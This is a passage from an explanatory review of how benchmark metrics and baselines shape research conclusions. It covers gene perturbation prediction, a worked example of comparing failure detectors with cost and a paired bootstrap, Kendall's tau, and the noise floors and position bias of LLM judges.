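| Deep network using chemistry only | 0.1113 (2) | 0.4977 (1) |
| Deep network using chemistry and similarity to known drugs | 0.1123 (3) | 0.5008 (2) |
| Copying the responses of similar drugs | 0.1166 (6) | 0.5105 (3) |
| Ridge regression on chemical descriptors | 0.1128 (4) | 0.5109 (4) |
| Ridge regression on fingerprints | 0.1100 (1) | 0.5126 (5) |
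| Mean predictor | 0.1155 (5) | 0.5390 (6) |

A fingerprint is a list of 2,048 yes-or-no entries that describe a molecule's structure, and ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. The fingerprint model has 4.8% less error than the mean predictor under the stand-in weighting and 4.9% less under the official one. Its rank falls because the other models improve more under the official weighting. The chemistry-only network goes from 3.6% better than the mean predictor to 7.7% better, and copying similar drugs goes from 1% worse to 5.3% better.

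The mean predictor does badly under both weightings, so the reversal concerns how linear models compare with deep networks. The differences are small but consistent across drugs. Under the official weights, the second network in the table beat the fingerprint model by 0.012, with a 95% interval from 0.010 to 0.014 over 5,611 drugs.

The stand-in weights also influenced the design of that network. Feeding it the measured responses of similar drugs raised the network's error by 1.9% under those weights, so Bisht and Agarwal left the responses out. They now think that decision should be retested under the official weights, which favour copying those responses.

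### How many genes to score

An evaluator who focuses on the genes that change most still has to decide how many to include. In *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models*, Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues (2026) compared eight methods on five test sets from each of six datasets. They ranked the methods by four metrics as they increased the number of genes from 50 to as many as 4,000. Squared error and correlation measure how accurately a method predicts the size of the changes, while precision and overlap measure how well its list of affected genes matches the measured list.

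When precision was the metric, the winner on the longest list differed from the winner on the list of 50 genes in 26 of 30 evaluations (86.7%). With each of the other metrics, the winner changed in at most a third of evaluations.

Part of the cause is how the evaluation software handles predictions. Many methods predict one profile per perturbation, while the real data contain many cells, so the software copies the profile once for each real cell. It then runs a Mann-Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two groups of values, to find genes that differ from untreated cells. The test treats the copies as independent observations.

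For example, suppose the predicted activity of a gene is higher than its activity in 60 of 100 untreated cells. As a single observation, this gives a z-score of 0.34 and a p-value of 0.73. With c copies and m untreated cells, the z-score grows by a factor of

√(c(m + 2) / B), where B = c + m + 1 − (c³ − c) / ((c + m)(c + m − 1)).

For 100 copies and 100 untreated cells, the factor is 7.62. The z-score becomes 2.61 and the p-value 0.009, although the prediction is the same.

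The test marked 67.1% of 620.9 million combinations of perturbation and gene as significant. It marked 69.2% when the prediction was just the average of the untreated cells, probably because many genes have a reading of zero in most cells, so their average is higher than most individual readings.

These inflated lists affect precision more than overlap. Precision is the number of matching genes divided by the length of the method's list, up to the chosen limit, while overlap divides by the length of the measured list. If 300 genes really changed and a method lists 4,000, its precision at a limit of 4,000 can't exceed 7.5%, however well it orders them, while a method that lists 600 could reach 50%.

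Panagopoulos and colleagues therefore based their main comparison on lists of 50, 100 and 200 genes, which reduces but does not eliminate the problem. The table shows five of the eight methods, with all scores multiplied by 100. Higher is better for every metric except squared error.

| Method | Squared error | Correlation | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest using known gene functions | 12.68 | 54.77 | 7.20 | 7.19 |
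| Random forest using a foundation model's features | 11.77 | 51.92 | 6.61 | 7.10 |
| Mean predictor | 12.40 | 48.92 | 6.15 | 6.65 |
| Linear model | 14.31 | 47.70 | 6.15 | 6.09 |
| GEARS | 16.53 | 45.21 | 6.29 | 6.33 |

The first random forest scores best on three metrics, and Panagopoulos and colleagues call it the best overall, but its squared error is higher than the mean predictor's. GEARS does worse than the mean predictor on every metric except precision.

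The mean predictor does well here even though the metrics cover only strongly affected genes. Panagopoulos and colleagues use untreated cells as the reference both for choosing those genes and for measuring their changes, so a method still gets credit for predicting the shared shift. Limiting the metrics to these genes therefore fixes only one of the two problems that Mejia and colleagues identified.

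### Were the new metrics chosen to rescue the models?

Miller and colleagues conclude that the metrics largely caused the earlier failures of deep models. A sceptic could reply that anyone who chooses a metric after a model has lost can usually find one on which it wins. The same six people wrote both papers that propose the new metrics. Five of them worked at Shift Bioscience, a biotechnology company in the field, and the sixth, Bo Wang, helped develop scGPT, one of the models that had lost.

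New metrics are common in the field. *Virtual Cell @ ICLR*, a review of a 2026 machine learning conference by the company laboratory Valence Labs, describes many papers that introduced a new model along with new metrics, then claimed the best results without testing many existing models.

The interests of Mejia and colleagues are a reason to check their metrics, and the controls allow others to do so. Anyone with the data can compare half of the cells with the mean predictor before running any model. Viñas Torné and colleagues, who work at universities, also found evidence of a shared shift. Mejia and colleagues report that GEARS struggled on new genes even under their own metrics, a result that would not help anyone trying to defend it.

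Deep models don't necessarily beat the mean predictor on a metric where the mean predictor scores badly. In the 1,000-gene example, suppose a model predicts a change of 1 unit for each of the 10 affected genes but guesses the direction at random. Its expected squared error on those genes is 2.04, about twice the mean predictor's. It would need to get more than three-quarters of the directions right to beat the mean predictor.

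But a metric can separate its controls well and still give bad predictions good scores. In the same example, predicting that every gene rises by 1 unit gives a lower error on the 10 affected genes than repeating the experiment, even though the prediction is false for the other 990. Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025), in *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, object to scoring only the most affected genes because such a test contains no negative examples. The weighted error reduces the problem by giving some weight to nearly all genes, but that weight may be very small.

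The weights may also make the positive control look better than it should. A gene whose measured activity is extreme by chance gets a large weight. If the positive-control cells also help to set the weights, their measurements include some of the same chance variation, which no model could predict. Evaluators can avoid this by using some cells to set the weights and others for the controls and the scoring.

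The case against plain squared error is therefore strong when the aim is to find specific effects. A model that loses to the mean predictor on that metric may still have learned something useful. The evidence that deep models are the best choice is much weaker. Even on the metrics that Miller and colleagues prefer, the models only sometimes beat the sum of two separate effects. Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* that benchmarks are most trustworthy when the people running them did not develop the methods being tested. Panagopoulos and colleagues tested only other people's methods and found that random forests did best.

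Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze suggest predicting outcomes that biologists care about directly, such as how fast cells multiply or whether immune cells become exhausted. Evaluators would then have less need to decide which of thousands of genes matter, though they would still have to choose the outcome.

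## Checks that show whether a result depends on the metric or baseline

An invented example shows how to check a claim step by step. A company's software processes payments, bookings and logins, and about 2% of runs fail unnoticed. A detector scores each run, and staff check the runs that score above a threshold. The developers of a new detector test it against the old one on 10,000 runs of each kind, with 200 failures in each set.

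| Dataset | Old: flagged | Old: failures caught | New: flagged | New: failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 150 | 80 | 450 | 140 |
| Bookings | 150 | 60 | 500 | 110 |
| Logins | 200 | 196 | 200 | 197 |

The new detector catches 447 of the 600 failures and the old one 336, so the developers announce that it catches a third more. Six checks reduce that claim step by step:

| Check | What remains |
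|---|---|
| 1. State the decision and fix the metric in advance | Costs 27% less than the old detector |
| 2. Report raw scores for both sides | Almost all of the saving is on payments and bookings |
| 3. Add a trivial rule and the best tuned alternative | Costs 6% less than the alternative |
| 4. Give both sides the same tuning and budget | Costs 4% less than the old detector |
| 5. Recompute on a second scale and a second kind of metric | Better on payments, slightly worse on bookings |
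| 6. Put an interval on the paired difference | Saves 170 units on payments (20 to 320), with no clear saving overall |

### From the headline to a fair comparison

The company has to decide which detector would cost it less. Suppose that checking a run costs one unit of staff time and a missed failure costs 20. Then

cost = runs flagged + 20 × failures missed.

On the payments dataset, the old detector costs 150 + 20 × 120 = 2,550 and the new one costs 450 + 20 × 60 = 1,650. Over all three datasets, the old detector costs 5,780 and the new one costs 4,210, a saving of 1,570.

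The developers need to choose this metric before they see the results, because standard metrics rank these detectors differently. Recall rises by a third, but average F1 falls from 0.593 to 0.577 because false alarms rise from 164 to 703. For decisions like this one, Maier-Hein and colleagues recommend a little-used metric called net benefit, which puts the benefit of each correct alarm and the harm of each false one on the same scale. Here catching a failure saves 19 units and a false alarm wastes one, so net benefit is proportional to failures caught minus 1/19 of the false alarms, and it ranks the detectors in the same order as cost does.

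The second check is to print the scores for each dataset. The table also includes the comparators that the next two checks add.

| Cost | Payments | Bookings | Logins | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag the 500 longest runs | 3,100 | 2,900 | 3,300 | 9,300 |
| Old detector, as published | 2,550 | 2,950 | 280 | 5,780 |
| Gradient boosting, tuned | 1,880 | 2,330 | 280 | 4,490 |
| Old detector, tuned | 1,820 | 2,280 | 280 | 4,380 |
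| New detector | 1,650 | 2,300 | 260 | 4,210 |

Even a perfect detector would cost 200 on each dataset, because staff would still check the 200 failures. On logins, the old detector costs only 80 more than that, so this dataset is saturated. The new detector saves 20 there by catching one more failure and raising one fewer false alarm.

The trivial rule, which flags the 500 longest runs, beats the published old detector on bookings, which suggests that the baseline is weak. The new detector's lead falls from 1,570 to 280 when the baseline is a gradient boosting model with tuned settings and threshold.

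Trivial rules can also perform about as well as real systems. Huang, Knight and Naprienko (2025), in *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark*, examined a test of how well software finds molecules that act on a given protein. Their rule involved no learning and scored each molecule by its resemblance to active molecules in the training data. Across 15 proteins, the rule's top 1% of molecules contained a median of 4.15 times as many active ones as a random 1% would. Two deep learning models that compare molecules' 3D shapes had the same median, though their means were slightly higher, at 4.66 and 5.21 compared with 4.35 for the rule.

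The fourth check is whether both methods were tuned with equal effort. The new detector's developers tried 20 settings and tuned its threshold on separate validation data, but they left the old detector's threshold at 0.5, which was too high for this task. Skipping a run with failure probability p costs 20p on average and checking it costs 1, so a run is worth checking whenever p is above 5%. With the same 20 settings and a tuned threshold, the old detector costs 4,380 and the new detector's lead shrinks to 170, so unequal tuning accounted for 89% of the original saving.

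### A second scale and a second kind of metric

Dividing each saving by the headroom gives 10.5% on payments, −1.0% on bookings and 25% on logins, an average of 11.5%. Logins account for most of that average, and their saving comes from a single failure and a single false alarm. The logins ratio is also very uncertain because the headroom is so small. Dividing the total saving by the total headroom gives 4.5%.

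The second kind of metric should not depend on the threshold. Suppose average precision rises from 0.43 to 0.47 on payments, falls from 0.28 to 0.27 on bookings and stays at 0.99 on logins. This matches the pattern in the costs and suggests that the new detector ranks payments better.

Other kinds of data need different versions of this check. Tobit regression suits survey scales with many answers at the maximum, and a scale-distortion test suits ordered answers. Positive and negative controls can show whether a metric detects the relevant differences at all.

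### The paired bootstrap

The last check asks whether another sample of runs could easily have given a different answer. The paired bootstrap estimates this by resampling the runs that the company already has:

1. For each payment run, record its cost under both detectors.
2. Draw 10,000 runs at random from the 10,000, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Add up each detector's cost on the same drawn runs, and subtract one total from the other.
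4. Repeat this at least 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

*Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) uses this procedure with 1,000 resamples and averages each method's scores over several training seeds within each resample.

Suppose the tuned detectors catch the same 128 payment failures. The new one also catches 12 that the old one misses, the old one catches 4 that the new one misses, and both miss 56. They share 270 false alarms, the new detector has 40 of its own, and the old one has 58. Weighting each additional failure caught 19 times as heavily as each false alarm avoided, the new detector's saving is 19 × (12 − 4) + (58 − 40) = 170.

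| Method | 95% interval, payments |
|---|---|
| Cost of the old detector | 1,496 to 2,144 |
| Cost of the new detector | 1,345 to 1,955 |
| Saving, treating the two costs as independent | −275 to 615 |
| Saving, paired | 20 to 320 |

The two separate intervals overlap heavily, but the detectors may still differ, because most of the uncertainty in each cost comes from the 56 failures that both miss. A resample that includes many of these failures raises both costs equally, so the increase cancels when one cost is subtracted from the other. The saving depends only on the 16 failures and 98 false alarms on which the detectors disagree.

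Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula behind this. If the standard errors of two scores are SE_A and SE_B, and r is the correlation between the systems' scores on individual cases, then

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B).

Here the standard errors are about 155 and 165 and r is 0.888, so the difference has a standard error of about 77. With r = 0, the standard error would be 227. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages such as accuracy or cost, because the formula gives the same answer. The bootstrap is more useful for F1 and average precision, which are not averages over cases. Software such as *evalci* (2026) returns both a paired significance test and a bootstrap interval.

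In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) examined 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard. For the same statistical power, unpaired tests needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as paired tests. Averaging repeated outputs can help further. In an example from Wang, two versions of a model tested on the same 500 programming tasks differed by 1.7 standard errors in a paired comparison, and by 3.5 after averaging over five consecutive training checkpoints.

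A significant result can still be fragile. Kotawala checks whether a benchmark is large enough to give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the observed size. This requires a gap of at least about 2.8 standard errors, and 11 of the 40 pairs don't meet this standard. One gap of 0.46 points has a p-value of 0.049 under one standard test and 0.054 under another, so whether it is significant at the 0.05 level depends on the test. The payments saving is 2.2 standard errors, so the company would need about 16,000 payment runs instead of 10,000 to meet Kotawala's standard.

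The interval is −192 to 152 on bookings and −61 to 401 for the three datasets together. Payments are also one of three datasets, so there were three chances to find a saving with the new detector. Multiplying the p-value of 0.026 by three to account for this gives 0.08, so the saving on payments justifies testing more payments before deciding whether to switch.

The bootstrap can also mislead. Both disagreements on logins favour the new detector, so no resample can favour the old one, and the interval is too optimistic. The bootstrap also assumes that runs are independent. If one customer's payments tend to fail together, the company should resample customers instead of runs. Miller found that accounting for this kind of dependence tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

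### Measuring agreement between metrics

Kendall's τ measures how far two metrics agree about a set of systems. For every pair of systems, the evaluator checks whether both metrics put the same one ahead. If C pairs agree and D disagree, with no ties,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

*Signal and Noise* (2025) shows that Kendall's τ is twice the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus 1. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 if half of the pairs agree and −1 for opposite rankings.

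On bookings, the tuned old detector ranks first by cost, followed by the new detector, gradient boosting and the trivial rule. Suppose average precision puts gradient boosting first and leaves the others in the same order. The two metrics then agree on the order of four of the six pairs, so Kendall's τ is (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33.

τ is easy to misread. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) puts it to good use by comparing a metric's ranking of models with a ranking by how useful they are for a later decision. But it interprets a τ of 0.8 as agreement on 80% of pairs, when the correct figure is 90%.

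*TabBioMed* reports the median τ between AUROC and other metrics over 48 datasets:

| Metric compared with AUROC | τ | Pairs of models that agree |
|---|---|---|
| AUPRC | 0.80 | 90% |
| Brier score | 0.52 | 76% |
| Log loss | 0.45 | 73% |
| Calibration error | 0.08 | 54% |

Calibration error measures how far predicted probabilities are from observed frequencies. Its ranking of methods is almost unrelated to AUROC's, so it is a much more demanding second metric than AUPRC.

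Metrics with a high τ can still rank different methods first. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (2026) compares six anomaly detectors on time series. Among the metrics that passed its tests, the mean τ was 0.78, but the top detector still differed between metrics on 63% of the series. Agreement can also depend on a metric's settings. Panagopoulos and colleagues found that precision and overlap ranked models of gene activity similarly when computed on 50 genes, but less similarly as more genes were included.

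### What to conclude when metrics disagree

If two metrics disagree, the evaluator should first check whether the differences are larger than the noise in each metric. On bookings they aren't, so that disagreement needs no further explanation. If the differences are real, the evaluator can report the trade-off or choose the metric that better fits the intended use.

At the published thresholds, the new detector in the example catches 111 more failures than the old one but requires 650 more checks, or about 5.9 checks for each extra failure. It is therefore the better choice when a missed failure costs more than about 5.9 checks. Reporting this figure is more useful than reporting the higher recall or the lower F1, because readers can compare it with their own costs. A missed failure costs this company as much as 20 checks, so the extra checks are worthwhile, though tuning the old detector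 gives most of the same benefit.

Liu and colleagues likewise treat disagreement between metrics as information about which errors a system makes. In a comparison of training methods in *What Broke & Why* (2026), for example, one method had the best validation accuracy after 40 steps, while another reached the highest reward within the full budget of 100 steps. The 40-step result is therefore little help in choosing a method for the full budget.

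### Naming one metric in advance

Running all these checks produces many results, and researchers can then report only the favorable ones. A useless method scored on five independent metrics has a 12% chance of showing a significant improvement on at least one, using the usual two-sided test at the 5% level. With 20 metrics the chance is 40%. Real metrics are correlated, which lowers these figures, but researchers can also choose between datasets, ways of averaging and stopping points, which raises them.

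Reporting the mean instead of the median can reverse which method looks better. Huang and colleagues looked at another comparison of the two 3D models, in which the software searched with one known molecule at a time. The original paper reported only medians, which were 1.46 and 1.80 for its models and 1.31 for a simpler baseline. The means were 2.18 for both models and 2.49 for the baseline.

Huang and colleagues present this as selective reporting, but the mean doesn't support a firm ranking either. The baseline scored 16.67 on one protein by placing one of that protein's six active molecules in the top 1%. Without that protein, the baseline's mean falls to 1.48 and the models' mean rises to 2.33.

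*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends naming one primary metric before the experiment, tied to the main claim, along with a few secondary metrics to report regardless of their results. *What Broke & Why* adds that researchers should also fix the training budget and report every metric for every method. The primary metric then decides the claim, and the secondary metrics show the trade-offs. Reporting only the primary metric would still prevent researchers from choosing a favorable one afterward, but it would hide those trade-offs. *Regime-Conditioned Evaluation in Multi-Context Bayesian Optimization* (2026) audited papers on methods for choosing which experiment to run next. It found that 80% reported only the final result or only progress along the way, although the winner can depend on which of the two is used to compare methods.

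A metric chosen early can still be a bad one, and habit seems to play a large part in the choice. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) covers 2,610 papers from three conferences. About 56% of relevant papers at a general machine learning conference used accuracy, while at a health conference 79% used AUROC and 34% used accuracy.

Maier-Hein and colleagues created Metrics Reloaded to replace habit with a procedure. From 2020 to 2022, a consortium of more than 70 specialists developed it through five workshops and nine surveys, revising each part until more than 75% agreed. The procedure has three steps:

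1. Describe the problem in a "fingerprint", which records facts such as how common each class is, which errors are worse and whether the system outputs scores or only labels.
2. Follow a decision tree from the fingerprint to a set of metrics.
3. Apply the metrics in a way that suits the data, for example by allowing for several images from one patient.

For classifiers, the tree can lead to a metric that covers all classes, a per-class metric at a set threshold, a metric for the whole ranking and a metric for the accuracy of the probabilities. For the failure detector, whose errors are not equally serious, it leads to expected cost or net benefit, along with a ranking metric. Maier-Hein and colleagues also recommend confidence intervals for every metric.

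They acknowledge that nobody has a correct answer to test such advice against, so it rests on consensus and worked cases. The framework was also designed for medical and biological images. In other fields, its main advantage is that a researcher can complete the fingerprint before there are any results.

### What published work reports

Current practice falls well short of these checks. Dhar and colleagues sorted four decades of criticism of evaluation methods into 22 concerns and compared them with the checklists that authors complete for two major publishers of AI research. One checklist addresses eight of the concerns and the other addresses six. Both cover statistical tests, but neither covers whether a better score makes a system more useful or whether the comparison was well designed. Their sample included no paper from 2022 to 2024 that dealt mainly with the reliability or settings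 of statistical tests, though Miller's 2024 paper shows that work on the subject continued.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured the smallest difference popular benchmarks can detect when an AI model judges the answers. It used about 350,000 judgments from nine judge models on four sets of questions, all on a scale from 0 to 5. The smallest detectable differences ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points, but the median gain in 60 published comparisons was 0.28 points.

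Asking more questions doesn't solve the problem, because judges differ in which systems they favour. In simplified form, the error variance of a system's score is

(variation between questions) / (number of questions) + (variation between judges) / (number of judges).

With one judge, adding questions does not change the second term. A bootstrap that resamples only the questions leaves out this term, and Anand found that the resulting intervals were too narrow by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8.

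The comparison of 0.28 with the floors is rough because most of the 60 gains came from benchmarks he had not measured. The 17 gains on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation questions, are better evidence. Their median was 0.17, and all 17 were below that benchmark's own floor of 0.54. A gain below the floor may still be real, and it may reappear whenever the same judge scores the answers, but it is weak evidence that other judges would agree.

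The scoring method matters more than the number of judges. When Anand asked judges which of two answers was better instead of asking for a score, their preferences for particular systems almost vanished. But a new bias appeared, and a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. That is larger than the median gain of 7.0 points in 53 published comparisons of this kind, so an evaluator who doesn't test both orders could conclude that a system is better when its answers were just shown first.

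Readers often lack the information to spot such problems. Of the 227 papers in Anand's audit that compared systems in this way, 45.8% reported any uncertainty and 19.8% said whether they had repeated the evaluation. The 19.8% is an upper bound because it includes papers that repeated the judging only to swap the order of the answers. A person who read 30 of the papers without seeing the automated labels put that share at 16.7%.

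### The choice of what to compare

Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, argue that researchers worry too much about the metric and too little about which items they compare. They studied measures of how similarly two systems arrange the same items. They tested whether AI speech models arrange vowels more like the vowels' known acoustic pattern than simple sound features do.

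The models led by 0.0545 on average, but two analysts who each picked five English vowel categories at random would report leads that differed by 0.146 on average. The number of categories hardly mattered. By contrast, three standard similarity measures gave almost the same ranking of 27 systems, with correlations from 0.94 to 0.97.

The paper's detailed results support a narrower claim than its title. Much of the agreement between measures comes from untrained systems that every measure ranks low. Without those systems, the correlation between two of the measures on English fell to 0.64. Rankings from two random choices of 14 vowel categories had a correlation of 0.84, so changing the measure affected the ranking more than changing the categories did. With only five categories, the correlation was 0.31, and the choice of categories mattered more. The three measures are also much more alike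 than recall and F1 are.

The failure detector's result depends on both the metric and the datasets included. Switching from recall to F1 reverses the published result. Leaving out the payments dataset reduces the final saving from 170 to zero, because the loss of 20 on bookings cancels the gain of 20 on logins. Khaous and Wisniewski found no summary of a set of categories that predicted the set's effect, and recommend listing every category. For the company, that means publishing the result for each dataset and recalculating the total with each one left out.
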